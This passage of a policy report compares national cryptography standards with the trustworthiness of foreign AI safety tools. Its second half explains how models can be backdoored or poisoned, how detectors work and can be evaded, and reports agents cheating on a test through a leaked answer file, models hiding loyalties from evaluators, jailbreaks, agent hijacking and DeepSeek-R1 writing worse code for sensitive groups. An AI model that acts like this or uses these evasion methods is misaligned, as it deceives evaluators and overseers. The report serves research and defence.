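China then took WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, the new security standard for Wi-Fi. In the March 2006 vote, 22% of members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i, according to InformationWeek. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI behind closed doors and had not disclosed its algorithms. China had declassified the encryption algorithm, then called SMS4, that January, but voting had begun three months earlier. Other members complained that WAPI did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment, or that they had faced intense lobbying.

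A second attempt did better at first. The Linux kernel wireless documentation notes that a majority voted for WAPI in January 2010, with the United States and Britain the main opponents. The talks that followed went badly, and China withdrew the proposal in 2011. At home, it had started requiring mobile phones with wireless networking to support WAPI. Manufacturers, including Apple, added WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi, so the phones still work on foreign networks, and hardly anyone uses the national standard.

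The algorithm did much better than the protocol. Renamed SM4, it belongs to a family that covers most everyday cryptographic needs. SM2 handles digital signatures and key exchange, SM3 is a hash function, and SM4 encrypts data in blocks. Their closest Western counterparts are elliptic-curve cryptography, SHA-256 and AES, respectively.

China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, assigns two restricted classes of cipher to state secrets and a third, commercial cryptography, to other information. The SM algorithms belong to the third class. Operators of critical infrastructure must use commercial cryptography where regulations require it and have its use assessed. The law does not name SM2, SM3 or SM4, but the assessors work from national standards that in practice call for them. Consumer products are exempt from import licences for their encryption, so a laptop sold in Shanghai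 can use AES like laptops sold elsewhere.

The United States has a similar rule for its own agencies. Federal departments that encrypt sensitive data must use products that a joint US-Canadian programme has validated, with algorithms that NIST has approved, so a product that offered only SM4 would not qualify.

China's algorithms have been entering ISO's standards. ISO/IEC (2018) added SM3 to the hash standard in the same edition as Streebog and the American SHA-3. A related Chinese scheme, SM9, followed in February 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), four months before SM4. The block cipher standard already included Camellia from Japan and SEED from South Korea alongside AES. No country has to use any of the listed algorithms, but a listing lets a government that requires its own cipher say that it is following an international standard.

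### One protocol, several national algorithms

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip found in most personal computers. It stores keys and keeps a record of the software that the computer loads as it starts. Each program computes a hash of the next one before running it, and passes the hash to the chip. The chip hashes this together with its existing record and keeps the result as the new record. If someone has tampered with any of the programs, the final record will be different. A company's server can request a signed copy of the record from the chip, and block the computer from the network if the record is wrong.

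The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium in which American companies are prominent, wrote the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The older version, TPM 1.2, had particular algorithms built in, including the American hash function SHA-1. China wanted its own algorithms in such chips, and in 2007 it published a specification for a rival, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). Computer makers then had to deal with two chips that did much the same job but used incompatible commands.

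TPM 2.0, which became an ISO/IEC standard in 2015, removed most of the reason for having two separate standards. Its commands no longer assume a particular algorithm. Instead, they include a number that identifies which one to use, such as 11 for SHA-256 or 18 for SM3. A chip can also keep two start-up records, one for each hash function, so a Chinese ministry can rely on the SM3 record and an American bank on the SHA-256 record while both run the same commands on the same model of chip.

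Algorithm agility lets each user of a shared protocol plug in its own choice of algorithm. It works because the algorithms have the same input and output formats. SHA-256 and SM3 both take a file of practically any length and return 256 bits. AES-128 and SM4 both encrypt a 128-bit block with a 128-bit key. To swap AI evaluations in the same way, states would first need an equally exact agreement on what goes into a test and what its result means.

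Web connections can also switch between national algorithms. When a browser contacts a website through TLS, the protocol behind the padlock symbol, it sends a list of the algorithms it can use, and the site picks one. In 2021 Chinese engineers published a specification for using SM2, SM3 and SM4 in TLS 1.3, the current version. A Chinese bank's website can therefore use SM4 with a browser that offers it and AES with a foreign customer's browser. The sharing is only partial, because China also has its own TLS-like protocol, in which a site presents separate certificates for signing and encryption.

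South Korea's online banking system lacked this kind of agility. In the 1990s, American export rules limited browsers sold abroad to weak encryption, so Korea designed its own cipher, SEED. Browsers did not support it, so Korean banks had to supply it through a plug-in that in practice required Internet Explorer. The United States relaxed the rules in 2000, but Koreans who preferred another browser had trouble banking online for many years afterwards. The fear of being cut off was enough to make Korea design its own cipher, without any need to suspect a backdoor.

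Agility also has drawbacks. Two parties that want to communicate still need at least one algorithm that both accept, and an attacker may try to push them towards the weakest one on their lists. Every extra algorithm is also more code to maintain. Protocol designers therefore remove old entries. *Deprecate Usage of ECC-GOST within DNSSEC* (Hardaker and Kumari, 2025) did this for two Russian algorithms in the system that authenticates internet address records. The removal need not be a sign of hostility, since the algorithms dated from 1994 and 2001 and Russia had issued newer standards in 2012.

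### The post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer could break the public-key algorithms in wide use today, including SM2. Every country therefore has to replace them and can again choose between a shared standard and a national one.

NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for proposals in December 2016. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. International teams that included many Europeans designed all three. The major browsers already use ML-KEM. Several allied governments recommend NIST's choices, although Germany's cybersecurity agency also recommends FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, which are more conservative schemes for agreeing on keys.

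South Korea held its own competition, chose four winners in January 2025 (two for signatures and two for establishing shared keys), and is now turning them into national standards. Three of the four depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions), as do the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Korea has therefore protected itself against a constant chosen in bad faith, but much less against a mathematical breakthrough on lattices, which could damage the Korean and American standards together.

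China started later, in February 2025, when a government-backed institute invited proposals worldwide for a new generation of public-key schemes, hash functions and block ciphers. It was still choosing in 2026. NIST took more than seven and a half years from its call to its first standards. At that pace China would reach that point in late 2032, though it may well move faster. In the meantime, Chinese engineers have proposed combining SM2 and ML-KEM in TLS. An attacker would have to break both, so neither side has to trust the other's algorithm completely.

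HAWK, a signature scheme designed by a largely European team, was a candidate in NIST's continuing search for more such schemes and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. Each lost bit of strength halves an attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for instance, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report, as PostQuantum.com reported that September.

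This is partly good news for open competitions, since the flaw came out before anyone relied on the scheme. But Anthropic had a model that most reviewers could not use at the time, and it chose to publish. An intelligence agency with an equally strong model could find such a flaw and keep it secret, which is similar to the old worry about the NSA's head start. Governments without access to the strongest models now have more reason to doubt a foreign algorithm and are also less able to check their own.

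### Which layers split

The split is deepest where governments buy or regulate, and shallowest where strangers need to connect.

| Layer | Split or shared? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Split, with shared lists | The United States, China, Russia and South Korea have their own algorithms. ISO lists many of them side by side, but kept Simon, Speck and Kuznyechik out of its general encryption standards. |
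| Protocol | Mostly shared | TPM 2.0 and TLS can carry national algorithms. WAPI failed abroad, though China still has some protocols of its own. |
| Product testing | Largely split | China and the United States run separate approval schemes for encryption products. Some other states accept each other's security certificates under the Common Criteria agreement. |
| Government use | Split | Chinese rules in practice require the SM algorithms in important systems. US agencies need algorithms approved by NIST, and Russia protects state information with its own. |
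| Ordinary commerce | Mostly shared | AES and Wi-Fi work almost everywhere, including on consumer devices in China. South Korea's years with SEED were an expensive exception. |

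## What can be hidden in an AI safety tool and what inspection can find

A cipher standard is a few pages of mathematics that a competent programmer can turn into working software and check. AI safety tools have more parts, of very different kinds. An evaluation has code that runs the test, a set of questions and often an AI model that grades the answers. A monitor built on an AI model consists mostly of weights, and an alignment technique depends on its training data. A hostile supplier could tamper with any of these, but the buyer would be far more likely to detect tampering in some than in others.

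### Code, questions and graders

Test code is the easiest part to check. A hostile supplier could add a line that throws away some of a rival's correct answers, or one that quietly sends the results abroad. A reviewer can find either by reading the code, and a government can compile the program itself to ensure it runs the code its reviewers read. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), tampered code is a well-understood risk, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence. Attackers can also hide code in a model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. A skilled saboteur might disguise a flaw as an honest bug, so a government that is still worried can have its own programmers write the test code from scratch, run both versions on the same answers and investigate any difference in the scores.

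Subject experts can check a test's answer key for errors, but they will find it harder to notice missing topics. Each question in a biology test could look fine even if the test had none about toxins, so the experts need their own list of topics to compare it with. The supplier may also have trained its own models on the questions, which would inflate those models' scores. Inspecting the questions would not reveal this, but testing the models on new ones could. If a model gets 90% of the supplied questions right but only 70% of equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on the supplied ones.

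Many questions have no single right answer, so testers often use an AI model as the grader. A dishonest grader could be slightly lenient towards models from one country, or give full marks to any answer that contains a secret phrase. People can detect the leniency by marking a sample themselves. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), an analyst at the American security company CrowdStrike scored 85 pieces of code by hand and found that the AI grader was 91% accurate at identifying the vulnerable ones. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. This kind of check measures the grader's average error and would almost certainly miss the secret phrase.

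Graders are easy to replace. The tester can keep the answers and have a model from another supplier grade them again. A phrase that fools one grader is unlikely to fool the other, so people need to review only the answers that the two grade differently.

### Why testing misses a rare trigger

A large trained monitor is much harder to inspect than Dual_EC_DRBG, which had two suspicious constants. The monitor has billions of weights, and even an honest supplier cannot explain why a particular weight has the value it does.

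A buyer can check that nobody swapped the weights in transit. The supplier publishes a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, and the buyer confirms that the file received gives the same number. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as the most promising defence against swapped models. It gives no protection if the supplier hid something in the original file.

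In the same report, Banerjee and Aarne rank what an attacker might put into a model. The crudest attack is sabotage, which makes the model less capable or less efficient, and ordinary performance tests will usually expose it. The next is a systematic political bias, which they regard as the least worrying way to turn a model to the attacker's purposes, because the bias is always present and an evaluator can find it by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. A basic backdoor is harder to find, since the model misbehaves only when it meets the trigger. The worst case is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker on its own initiative, needs no trigger and conceals what it is doing from evaluators. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models were not yet capable enough for this but might be in the near future.

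Random tests find a bias much more easily than a backdoor. Suppose a monitor correctly sorts 3,000 messages that a government chose at random. A monitor that got one message in 1,000 wrong would pass this test only about 5% of the time, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. The government can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. In general, if there are no failures in n random tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

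But that limit applies only to messages like the ones in the test, and an attacker does not choose messages at random. Suppose the backdoor opens for one 64-bit pattern. A million random tries would have about a 5 in 10¹⁴ chance of hitting it, so the monitor could pass a million tests and still let through every message that the attacker sends.

Triggers that a model learns from examples are usually less exact. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token (a word or a piece of one) is enough. A small language model might have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a tester could try them all. The tester would still have to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but much harder if the model is a monitor that fails to flag one kind of message.

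### Backdoors that no outside test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that choosing test inputs more cleverly would not help to find one kind of backdoor. Their proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Given a secure signature scheme, every classifier has a backdoored version whose answer the key holder can change by altering an input very slightly. An outsider cannot feasibly find even one input on which this version differs from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature. Seeing some of the altered inputs does not help an outsider to make new ones.

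In the paper's example, a bank buys a model for approving loans. The supplier could plant a backdoor in the model, then sell applicants instructions for changing the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves. A guard model's supplier could use the same kind of backdoor to get a forbidden message past the filter.

A buyer who has the weights is better off. The signature check is part of the network, and an inspector can easily find it, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). The inspector still could not trigger the backdoor, but would have a strong reason to refuse the tool.

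Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, but only for two types of very simple network. Each type has a single hidden layer with random weights that training never changes. A supplier can plant a backdoor in such a network that no feasible examination of the weights and training data would detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For one type, these are lattice problems, the family that ML-KEM also depends on.

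The supplier has to tamper only with the random numbers, so the backdoor could still be there even if the supplier proved to the buyer that it had run the agreed training program on the agreed data. The buyer would also need to supply the random numbers or have proof of where they came from. John Kelsey had more or less the same question about the origin of Dual_EC_DRBG's constant Q. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, one of whom gives an NSA address, rebuilt the lattice version in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). They found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models in their statistical tests.

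None of this proves that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in one of today's large language models, which have many layers and whose training normally adjusts all of them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks, where even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one. However, the first layer must again be random and frozen, and the later layers must meet strict conditions. The paper also describes a weakness in the 2022 lattice version. An outsider without the key can fool the model more effectively than the keyholder can, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

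Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two standard types of image classifier. They conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody could detect these in practice. They also describe backdoors that Draguns and colleagues built into language models, which nobody can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, though an inspector might notice that something is there.

The theorem therefore matters most for a tool that the buyer can only query, such as a monitor that runs on the supplier's computers, because no amount of outside testing can rule out a backdoor in it. A buyer who has the weights of a large model can inspect them for a backdoor. Nobody has proved that such an inspection must fail, but no known method is sure to succeed.

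### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes cleaning suspect models without first finding out whether anything is hidden in them, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The approach builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and its maker has secretly made it get 20 + 35 wrong. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for 20 + 61, which is 81, and for 35 − 61, which is −26 and counts as 74. The user then asks for 81 + 74, which is 155, so the program gives the correct answer, 55, without ever being asked for 20 + 35. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, in case one of the numbers happens to trigger the error.

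The trick works because a simple rule connects the answer to one sum with the answers to other, random ones. The proofs in the 2024 paper cover such tasks, where the right answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula or certain other simple patterns. For these tasks, the user doesn't need to see the weights. But no known formula connects whether one message asks for help with a nerve agent to whether random other messages do, so the method does not yet help anyone who has bought a guard model.

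A buyer could instead train the suspect model further to try to remove the backdoor, but the results are mixed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can build a network that the standard training method will not change. Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer training method that removed them more successfully without knowledge of the trigger. A buyer who never found the backdoor also has no good way to check that training removed it.

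### Poisoned training data

Someone other than the supplier may have planted the hidden behavior, because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. They say that the Chinese company DeepSeek used this text in training its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

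Souly, Rando and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment on poisoning training data, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000.

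The team got a similar result when it poisoned a later stage of training. It taught an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study is good evidence against the common assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very difficult to poison. It is weaker evidence that finished products contain such backdoors, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, the models were small by current standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do next. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

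This makes it harder for governments to assign blame. If inspectors find a backdoor in a foreign monitor, its supplier can plausibly say that an outsider put it there. Building the monitor at home does not eliminate the risk of a backdoor, because a domestic developer can train on the same poisoned public text.

### What the detectors can find

Microsoft's scanner is among the best detectors so far. It works because models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and picks out suspicious phrases. It then ranks the phrases by how strongly each one takes over the model's attention and makes its output predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

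Thirteen is a small number, though, so by the same reasoning as before, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. At that rate, a government that scanned 100 unsabotaged foreign monitors might accuse about 20 of their suppliers of sabotage.

The researchers had also planted the backdoors themselves, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and in those 41 models the trigger produced a fixed response. The scanner did less well when the trigger made a model write insecure code, which varies each time. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested this way, but not all. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a monitor that the supplier hosts.

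Vaguer triggers are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether any would reveal the trigger, and only one was related to the backdoor.

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied 216 models that inserted an attacker's chosen content whenever they did a particular task, such as writing verse. The method looks for the tasks on which the suspect training changed a model most, then for words that keep appearing in its new answers but never in the old ones. It caught strong biases more reliably than weak ones and raised few false alarms. The method works without the weights but needs the earlier version of the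 model, which a foreign supplier may not want to hand over.

A hostile intelligence agency would also surely read the published research on detectors and design backdoors to evade them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar then trained models to evade the method. With one form of evasion, the method failed on all 16 models, though the evasion sometimes ruined the backdoor as well. Another form defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

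Khilar's models were small, with at most about 500 million parameters. In other work that Khilar cites, a method for spotting tampered weights made no mistakes on models with 1.5 billion parameters but did only somewhat better than guessing at 7 billion. This is consistent with the findings of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) records that the programme settled on two methods, looking for anomalies in the weights and trying to reconstruct the trigger. Khilar quotes TrojAI's conclusion that the weight-based method "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

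*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned examples cannot give a model a backdoor that only the attacker can understand. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many examples can learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this result. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack has already happened. The proof also does not apply to attackers who write the weights directly, as a hostile supplier can, so it is more reassuring about strangers who poison the web.

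### Alignment data and the case of DeepSeek's code

Alignment data are ordinary text, so a reviewer would soon notice comparisons that always preferred the answer flattering to one government. Reviewers can miss subtler tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge had exact details of how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce, but still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. In another experiment, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared anywhere in the data, and the model learned both by generalising from its training data. Because reading the data can miss such tampering, a government that wants to be sure of its alignment data has to write its own or pay somebody it trusts to do so, and must still check the resulting model.

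Training can also have effects that nobody intended. CrowdStrike may have found an example in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or a healthcare provider run by Uyghurs. The descriptions were irrelevant to the programming itself. The researchers sent every combination to each model they tested five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

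R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no such description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each description received 250 answers, so 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. With 121 descriptions, a few large gaps will appear by chance. The analyst's 85 hand-scored answers are also too few to show whether the grader was equally accurate for every description. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. The researchers ran the weights on their own machines, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot be the cause.

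CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely, although this looks like the sort of trigger a hostile supplier would plant. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow them. That training could have taught the model to associate certain names with bad things in general, so it may do worse work when those names appear. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow matter makes a model behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike presents this as a possible explanation and has not tested it.

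The effect also spread to a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. The smaller version showed largely the same pattern as the full model, often more strongly. A developer who uses a foreign model's answers as alignment data could import such a fault without either side knowing.

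## American and British evaluations and other states' access to the models

CrowdStrike could test DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines because DeepSeek had published the weights. A government that wants to test the strongest American models needs the developer's consent. For eighteen days in June 2026, consent was not enough for two of those models because the US government had barred foreigners from accessing them.

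### How UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint test of the model on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The two institutes chose to test for cyberattacks and left out biological weapons, political bias and everything else. Outsiders can see a tester's choice of threat but not always the reasons for it, which may come from secret intelligence. A tester who looked only at subjects on which a rival's models do badly could mislead readers with accurate figures.

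The tester then needs tasks that represent the threat. One set was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, built on 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The other set, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking all the way through it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. Anyone can read the ExploitBench tasks and decide whether they are fair, but an outsider without a copy of The Last Ones has to rely on the institutes' description. The institutes acknowledge that nobody defends the network, that setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and that the designers left a way in on purpose.

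UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and its hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some of their tests. For the closed American models in the comparison, they used versions that are unavailable to the public, with the system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters that a company puts around a model, and they would have blocked many of the tasks.

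Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into getting a model to perform well. A model can attack a network only if the tester gives it software for running commands and reading the results, and it does better with more time. Kimi K3 had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the network. Much smaller choices can matter too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt that Z.ai supplies. A tester who left out the prompt would have made a Chinese model look weaker, and few readers would have noticed. To guard against this kind of error, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. The two institutes report no such check for Kimi K3, so outsiders have less assurance that the tests captured the model's best performance.

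ExploitBench awards up to 16 marks for each flaw, on a scale that runs from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the marks but never reached full code execution in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. The rule for zero failures described earlier also applies to zero successes, and it puts Kimi K3's true rate of full code execution on tasks like these below about 7% with 95% confidence, so the gap between it and the best models is real. Training on the public benchmark cannot explain Kimi K3's low score, because it would have raised the score.

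The network test is less conclusive. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The two strongest models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 were as good as the one that succeeded seven times, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time, so Kimi K3 is probably worse. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

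CAISI also combines its results into a single score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The other models' cyber scores came from several benchmarks, but Kimi K3's came only from ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern one piece of software. The institutes therefore gave its score a wider margin of error, but that margin cannot show whether Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at other kinds of hacking.

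Evaluation scores can be wrong because models cheat. CAISI once found that AI agents had got the answer to a hacking challenge from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. An outsider could catch this only with the full record of what the agents did.

Publication lets readers compare results across reports. CAISI put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4% on 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%. The difference may come from a harmless change in the set-up and would not alter the ranking, but a suspicious government would want such a difference explained.

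A government that doubts published test results can check them itself if the model has open weights. It can download the model, verify that it has the right file, run ExploitBench and compare the scores. This takes expensive chips but nobody's permission, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that others already hold. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, on its own servers, without sending anything to Z.ai. A sceptic in Delhi or Beijing could repeat the tests of the Chinese model but not those of the American models in the comparison, because these stay on company servers, in versions that the companies show to very few people.

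### CAISI's studies of DeepSeek

An earlier CAISI study was much broader and drew much more criticism. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, describes tests of seven models on 19 benchmarks. Three were DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four were American (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

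The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safety training, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent reads while doing a job. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, while the leading American model did so in none.

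CAISI then asked the models 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. He said that American AI "dominates" and that the results show why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Foreign readers would probably remember his version rather than CAISI's more careful one. According to MeriTalk, the centre called its results preliminary and said that they did not amount to an endorsement of any system.

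Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without safety restrictions and so has a stake in the argument, called the study a political hit piece. Some of Hartford's complaints in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* are weak. For instance, Hartford asks why CAISI tested no other open models, but it tested gpt-oss, which is open. Hartford is right that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the results from its private benchmarks, though CAISI has a good reason to keep the questions private, since developers cannot train on questions they have not seen. Hartford also points out that the study reports no backdoor in DeepSeek's weights, which matters because many people took the warnings about "adversary AI" to mean that CAISI had found one.

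The complaint about political bias is the hardest to answer, because testers have considerable control over the result through their choice of questions and language, even if they leave the scoring alone. CAISI asked every model the same questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives, but had no matching set on narratives the American government favours. The test can therefore show that DeepSeek's models repeat party claims more often, but not that American models are more neutral overall. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese on these questions. CAISI had enlarged the question set by then, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in its September study.

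CAISI's later assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no test of this kind. They are also drier in tone and include results favorable to the Chinese models. For example, no publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI (2026) reported in May that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On public exam-style benchmarks, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scoring 90% against 91% on graduate science questions and 97% against 92% on one mathematics set. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6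 scored 60%. On a largely private set of reasoning puzzles, the scores were 46% and 63%. V4 Pro also did worse on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI has made public.

V4 Pro scored 800 points on CAISI's combined scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Under the scale's formula, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, which is common and would explain the pattern. A Chinese official could reply that CAISI wrote a private test that suits American models. CAISI says that it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, which would rule out picking the unflattering ones afterwards. Outsiders cannot verify this, but CAISI could use a simple method from cryptography and publish a hash of the list, and of the private questions, before the test begins. It could then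 release the originals once it retires them, so that anyone could confirm that nothing had changed.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

President Trump's Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a secret evaluation process alongside CAISI's published tests. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

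A developer can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if big developers decline to join, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

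Under the new scheme, the three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe NIST as "relegated to a consultative role" and could not tell whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing or run parallel to it. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

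As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA has the secret expertise and NIST is the civilian face of the process. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, as it did then. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos, the company's strongest hacking model, in operations against adversaries. If so, the NSA judges how dangerous such models are to release and also benefits from having them before anyone else. During those 30 days it could, in principle, use a new model to look for flaws in foreign software.

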